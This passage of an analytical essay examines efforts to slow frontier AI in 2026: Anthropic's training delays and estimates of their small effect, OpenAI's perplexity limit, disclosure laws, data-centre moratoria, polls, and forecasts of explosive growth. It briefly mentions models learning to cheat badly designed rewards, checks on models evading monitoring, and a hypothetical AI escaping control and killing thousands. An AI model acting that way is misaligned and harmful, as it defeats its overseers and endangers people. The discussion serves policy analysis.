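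In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the companies set their own pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all suit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its false accounts.

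Amodei has since conceded much of this. In his next essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he asked for laws. But the steps Anthropic has taken are still voluntary.

### What Anthropic's delays achieved

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced three delays:

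- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for preventing misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The article also reports that smaller research projects will continue during the delay and that the company is moving well over 100 people to security and safety work.

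The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, used a computer model of how AI gradually takes over AI research to estimate how much these delays slow AI progress. The researchers compared the dates at which AI would reach certain abilities with and without each measure, and took the median of a wide range of results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, mainly because it holds up one large training run while research continues. Anthropic can use whatever it learns during those six weeks in the run when it starts.

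Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the delay would be no more than a month.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic continues it, because it would then apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same computer model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence. It also tests the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on all leading companies.

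| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because delaying one model also delays its use in building the next. The total delay stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the 60-day and 90-day waits also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

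None of these measures comes close to the delay of a year or two Amodei hoped for. A delay of 126 days would be at the short end of the pauses Bostrom found worthwhile. If explosive growth followed, the world economy would be about 8% smaller at any later date than without the delay.

Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km an hour to 50. After the second essay, Häggström raised the proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Lifland is more positive about the waiting period and would like it to be longer. He would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

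Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The post accepts that some part of the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

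The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, but investors evidently did not see six weeks as a serious loss.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The labs would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The proposal would delay development rather than cap it, since OpenAI intends to continue once the safeguards are ready.

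The yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and contains the same information as pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it the week before. A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power, which would miss gains from using that power more efficiently. A commentator from the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that much of the recent progress seems to come from such gains.

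Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that pretraining loss leaves out too much. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This training can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher score means a more capable finished model.

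| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the much more capable o3. Kaplan also expects that companies would manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could make AI more dangerous, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine several safeguards, including tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and waiting periods.

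Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project are more favorable to the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They agree that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the slowdown and save them up. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, AI could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would still adopt it, because even a temporary delay leaves more time for safety work and because the companies could improve a flawed rule later.

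The proposal has not slowed AI so far. As Constantin notes, OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

### Laws about disclosure and laws about speed

Governments have passed several laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require companies to describe and check what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's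 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban could have slowed a release, but the final law left it out.

Of the measures taken so far, the EU's AI Act comes closest to slowing AI. Since August 2025 it has required the developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can also make a company restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market. This power covers only sales in Europe, so the company could continue to train the model and sell it elsewhere.

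Disclosure can slow a company indirectly, since customers or courts may react to an alarming report. It also provides a basis for any later limit on the speed of AI development. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one as its actual policy, which suggests that companies can easily treat disclosure requirements as paperwork.

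Some of the most capable models may fall outside these laws. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold. But the disclosure shows how quickly better methods can make a limit on computing power out of date, a problem that verification schemes also face.

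Amodei wants a federal law that would let the government block both the training and the release of a model. No American law does this today. The closest thing to a working limit on the pace of AI is America's restrictions on chip exports to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The restrictions contribute to this gap and probably slow Chinese AI, but they were designed to keep America ahead and do nothing to slow the most advanced companies.

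### Washington, Beijing and the declarations

In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy. His administration has since accepted some safety measures that do not slow AI development. Several leading companies signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei says the agreement recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

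China's first response to Amodei's plan was hostile. Alberto quotes a description of it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, since the plan keeps the restrictions on selling chips to China. Chinese officials have nonetheless become more worried about safety. In November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that uncontrolled acceleration in AI could threaten human survival, though neither the promise nor the essay was an offer to slow down.

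American officials mostly object to slowing AI because they think China would catch up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Amodei accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. ChinaTalk estimates that lead at six to seven months. The lead could survive a longer slowdown than this suggests, because Chinese labs gain about half a year by learning from American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. On these numbers, the United States could adopt a 60-day waiting period on its own and still stay ahead. The obstacle may be psychological, since nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead the country needed to be before it could relax.

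International declarations have been even less demanding. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding, and at the current pace AI would advance a lot in that year.

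### Limits on data centres

Data centres have met much more practical resistance than AI models, mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. They use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and people who live nearby fear higher bills, noise and the loss of farmland. Limits on data centres resemble the caps on energy and computing that post-growth economists want, and they are the only limits discussed here that governments have enforced on a large scale.

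Three small, rich countries acted first:

| Country | Limit | Main reason | What happened to building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No new data centres from 2019 to 2022, then strict quotas | Electricity and land | Much of it moved to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia |
| Ireland | Almost no new grid connections around Dublin from about 2021 | Electricity, since data centres use over a fifth of the national supply | Slowed around Dublin. In late 2025 the regulator began to allow new sites that bring their own power |
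| Netherlands | Nine-month freeze on the largest data centres in 2022, then only two permitted areas | Land and electricity | Meta gave up a huge project at Zeewolde |

In the United States, most of the limits are local. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. By early 2026, dozens of towns and counties had adopted temporary bans, including St. Charles, Missouri, which passed a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025. Statewide limits have been harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved a freeze on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

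When a local government blocks a data center, the company usually moves or redesigns it rather than giving up. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center, partly because of the water it would use. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, redesigned the project to use less water and continued under the county's rules. Moving or redesigning a project takes time and money, so many such refusals together could slow construction somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

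In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI during August and September 2026, uniting people on the left and right who had distrusted each other. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres. A national ban would be much harder to avoid than a local one, though companies could still build in other countries, as they did when Singapore stopped allowing new data centres.

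### The money on the other side

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centres. In 2024 and early 2025, opponents blocked outright $18 billion worth of American data-centre projects, which is about as much as Nvidia now makes in data-centre sales every 15 days.

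Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to combine this investment with restraint. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way, and by the end of the month the market valued it at around $1.3 trillion. Karpf notes that before the sale, the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If that is a yearly figure, it is about a quarter of current world output. A six-week delay doesn't shrink that potential market, but a lasting cap on growth would shrink it a lot. Anthropic's shareholders would therefore have good reason to fight a cap.

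## Opinion polls, expert judgements and forecasts

Voters far outnumber the shareholders of AI companies, and most American voters think AI is moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, including one by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
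|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 voters | The use of AI is moving "too quickly" | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | US companies should slow down or stop AI development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | They should slow down or stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | Not published | Not published |
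| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 voters | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Polls by CBS and Quinnipiac, taken within two weeks of each other, both asked what AI companies should do, but their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error explains only a few of these. Quinnipiac included a safety check only in the options to stop or slow down, so anyone who wanted a check had to choose one of those two. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll.

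An even stricter proposal won more support among Republicans than the one CBS asked about. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm. Overall, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. People had barely heard of the bill, and support for new proposals often falls once opponents campaign against them.

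Similar majorities have favoured a slower pace since at least August 2023, while AI development has sped up. That month, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

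Most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A slowdown agreed with China could satisfy both the wish to slow down and the wish to stay ahead, but a slowdown by America alone could do so only while its lead lasted. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when a December 2025 poll asked voters to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and some of the eight in ten may have wanted better testing at the same speed.

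### Opinion in other countries

In mid-September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue to gain significant benefits. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% supported a pause and 31% to 40% supported continuing, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll.

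On average, 12% of respondents also said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Few people behave as though they expect this, so some of these respondents were probably expressing general unease.

Digi24's Romanian report on the same poll, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, adds that 53% of Canadians and Britons would let their country fall behind in AI to put safety first. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so Canada and Britain have less of a lead to lose. Almost half of 2024 Trump voters said that America must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Trump voters were split on the pause itself, with 44% in favour and 40% against.

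People in much of the world are more cheerful about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Continental Europeans are less hostile than Americans. In a nine-country survey, half of Americans said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans (Social Europe, *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*). More than 40% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians were neutral or did not know whether AI was good or bad.

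Opinion in China matters more for a slowdown than opinion in Canada or Hungary, but pollsters have published much less about it. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's online panel in China is more urban and educated than the country's population. The question was also not about speed, so respondents who like AI products may still want their makers to slow down. Even so, the Chinese government probably faces less public pressure to slow AI than the American government.

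### Why majorities may not get their way

Nearly eight in ten American voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). But respondents did not have to rank AI against prices, health care or immigration, so their answers don't show whether the issue would affect their votes. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 very few named AI. The break-ins of summer 2026 may have changed that.

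Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to choose. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. A president can survive such a rating if his critics vote mainly on other issues.

Politicians have nevertheless noticed the polls. Data centres became an issue in major races before the November midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, California governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study whether the most advanced models need a compulsory off switch. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen joined calls for a pause the same month.

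Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, expects fear of AI to fade. He told Politico that most people have not yet felt its benefits but have heard many frightening stories about its future. In five of the six countries in the Politico poll, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI.

In the United States, greater use of AI has mostly not come with less concern about it. Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, but they are also more likely to want a slower pace. Between June and December 2025, the share of voters who used AI monthly rose by six points to 48%. In December, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

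None of these polls measured how much people would give up to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll, most Americans said economic growth should be an important aim of AI policy, and about eight in ten said the same of human control and of protecting workers. Explosive growth could force them to choose between these aims.

A poll about data centres shows how quickly support can change when people are told the cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. Here the cost made people less favourable to AI, but a slowdown would cost them much more. The household on $50,000 described earlier would miss a rise of $1,125 a month, and nobody has tested whether people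 would still support a slowdown at that cost.

The promise of new jobs could also weaken support for strict AI rules. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey that asked people in 11 countries how strictly governments should regulate AI at work, and varied the described effects on employment. Demand for strict rules was highest when people lost jobs and firms made no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This held across the political spectrum. A government that wanted fast growth might therefore reduce opposition by protecting people's incomes, without making AI safer.

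### Could regulation block explosive growth?

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu assessed regulation as one of nine objections to explosive growth. They thought this objection had become stronger over the previous decade because the best AI now needs huge quantities of data and chips. Governments can find large data centres, and courts can rule that companies may not train on other people's work. A government could also restrict the largest training runs or keep unsupervised AI out of places such as courtrooms and hospitals. Large and visible failures of AI systems might frighten people into imposing such restrictions.

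They doubted that such rules would hold worldwide for several decades. AI that could replace workers would be worth far more than any other recent invention, and governments that saw it as a matter of national security would not fully cooperate. They therefore expected AI regulation to resemble the partial success of nuclear arms control, not the much stricter regulation of nuclear energy.

Enforcement would also become harder every year as training costs fell, and a government would eventually have to watch almost everyone who owned a computer. Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $105,000 in ten years. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little energy and data, so the cost could fall much further.

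Erdil and Besiroglu thought limits on training runs above roughly 10^27 operations would be enforceable for some time. That already looks optimistic, because such a limit would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Reserving some jobs for people would slow growth less than one might expect. Suppose the law reserves a share f of all tasks for humans, AI does the rest almost without limit, and displaced workers move into the reserved tasks. In one of the paper's more pessimistic cases, where abundance in one task does little to make up for scarcity in another, output could still rise by a factor of

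f^(−1.5)

If f is 10%, output rises 32-fold. If f is 25%, it rises eightfold, about the same as eight years of 30% growth. Even if the law reserved half of all tasks, output could almost triple. Growth would be explosive only if these gains came quickly. An eightfold rise over 20 years is about 11% a year, so a government that reserved a quarter of all tasks could still prevent explosive growth by phasing in automation of the rest slowly.

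Erdil and Besiroglu cited Britain's failed ban on exporting industrial machinery as historical evidence. The ban's failure is good evidence that other countries can obtain a valuable technology, but Britain was not trying to do without the machines itself. They acknowledged that there are hardly any historical cases of governments regulating something that could raise output tenfold.

They concluded that regulation was "unlikely" (defined as a 10% to 33% probability) to block explosive growth. If AI able to do nearly all human work arrives, they rated explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%).

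If that second figure is 50% and regulation is independent of every other obstacle, removing the risk of regulation would raise the chance of explosive growth to between 56% and 75%. But the obstacles are probably related. If AI turns out to be less valuable than expected, governments will find it easier to restrict, and growth will be slower anyway. Removing the risk of regulation would then raise the chance of explosive growth by less.

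### Besiroglu against Clancy

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do, and the economist Matt Clancy gave 10% to 20%. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, for at least ten years. Clancy interpreted this as income per person growing by 20% a year.

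Clancy reasons from past automation. Suppose invention requires many different tasks, and machines take over 1% of them each year. The workers who did those tasks can move to the remaining ones, but invention also gets harder, so each remaining task needs 1% more work every year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up a great deal or machines take over every task.

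Besiroglu expected that kind of acceleration. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to reorganise factories around them. An AI system that could do anything a person can do would take over many tasks at once, and companies could add AI workers by buying more chips.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent explosive growth together, though he did not think any one of them would be enough. For example, crops take time to grow, researchers have to wait for diseases to progress, and many people want human judges and live musicians. Besiroglu replied that researchers with a thousand times more thinking power could run many experiments at once and design them better.

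Regulation explains only a small part of their disagreement. Clancy's list includes drug approval, planning permission and professional licences. These rules are bottlenecks, but governments did not write them to slow growth. He deliberately left out future regulation of advanced AI, calling it "a whole can of worms". Besiroglu thought regulation could plausibly keep growth near its historical rate but was not confident that it would. Neither discussed a society that could grow by 20% a year but voted not to. The gap of 45 to 55 points comes mostly from their disagreement about whether such growth is possible. If Clancy is right, there would be much less fast growth that society could choose to slow.

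Besiroglu also raised the possibility that voters would lose the power to choose. Workers can strike or protest because the economy needs them. If AI made their labour almost worthless and governments could automate the suppression of protests, the people who profited from fast growth might write the rules. A slowdown that depends on popular support would then have to begin before AI had replaced most workers.

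These views date from 2023. Besiroglu has since become more confident that nobody can refuse such a technology, as his 2025 essay with Barnett and Erdil shows. Clancy noted in the debate that AI developers had increased the computing power used for training about 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on growth. World growth is still about 3% a year, although AI has become much more capable.

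The two agreed to talk again once income per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%.

### Which forecasts already include a slowdown

A forecast of explosive growth can leave out deliberate restraint or include it, explicitly or implicitly. Davidson's 60% probability that human-replacing AI would cause explosive growth excludes it. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate already includes it, so lowering their figure because people might refuse such growth would count some of the restraint twice.

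| Forecast | Chance of explosive growth | Deliberate restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, if AI can do nearly all work | 33% to 66% | Included, with a 10% to 33% chance that regulation blocks it |
| Besiroglu, 2023, if AI can do most or all tasks | 65% | Included as regulation, without a separate figure |
| Clancy, 2023, on the same condition | 10% to 20% | Existing rules included, future AI rules set aside |

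In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, gave about a 3% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100. This forecast was unconditional. It took into account the chance that capable AI never arrives, every bottleneck and any deliberate slowdown, so it does not show how much the superforecasters expected deliberate restraint to slow growth. The forecast is also out of date. The same superforecasters expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, but it did so in 2025.

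Forecasts of an AI pause depend heavily on how the question defines a pause. If a question asked whether a leading company would announce a delay in training during 2026, Anthropic's six-week delay would resolve it as "yes", despite having a tiny effect on progress. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, a question about a national moratorium would also resolve as "yes", even if Chinese companies carried on as before. A forecast would be more informative about explosive growth if the question required the United States and China to agree to stop the same kinds of training, let inspectors verify compliance, and keep to the agreement for several years.

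### Multiplying three chances

A slowdown has to pass three tests, so its chance of success is

W × C × L

W is the chance that enough states want a slowdown. C is the chance that, if they do, the slowdown covers every producer able to grow explosively. L is the chance that a slowdown with that coverage lasts long enough to prevent explosive growth. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

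| Illustration | W | C | L | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Favourable | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Cautious, but enough states certainly want it | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Cautious, but it only has to last a few years | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 16% |

The results happen to cover nearly the same range as Erdil and Besiroglu's 10% to 33% for regulation. The inputs here are invented, so the similarity is not evidence for either set of numbers.

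Public opinion mainly affects W. In the cautious case, raising W to certainty increases the chance of success by five percentage points, while doubling C increases it by seven. Campaigners who have already persuaded most of the public may therefore gain more from working on verification and treaties. The last row describes a delay of a few years, which is easier to achieve but would probably only postpone explosive growth.

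A disaster could raise all three chances at once. If an AI system escaped control and killed thousands of people, more governments would want a slowdown. Rivals would have more reason to believe that the others were frightened too, which is what cooperation requires in an assurance game. The memory might then keep the rules in place for decades, as it has for nuclear power. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a disaster while a slowdown is still possible, and that the favourable numbers apply if it happens and the cautious ones if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is then

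0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 7% = 15%

Averaging the three inputs before multiplying them would give only 13%, because this leaves out their tendency to rise together. C could also be lower for some kinds of disaster. If one country attacked another with AI, for example, the victim might want faster development for its own defence.

A single dominant country would change C the most. If the United States or China controlled nearly all the advanced chips, it could impose a slowdown without persuading its rivals, and C might be 0.9. W would then be the chance that this one government wanted a slowdown. If W were 0.4 and L stayed at 0.4, the chance of success would be 14%. If W were only 0.2, it would be 7%, the same as in the cautious case. W might well be nearer 0.2 for a government that had become dominant by racing ahead.
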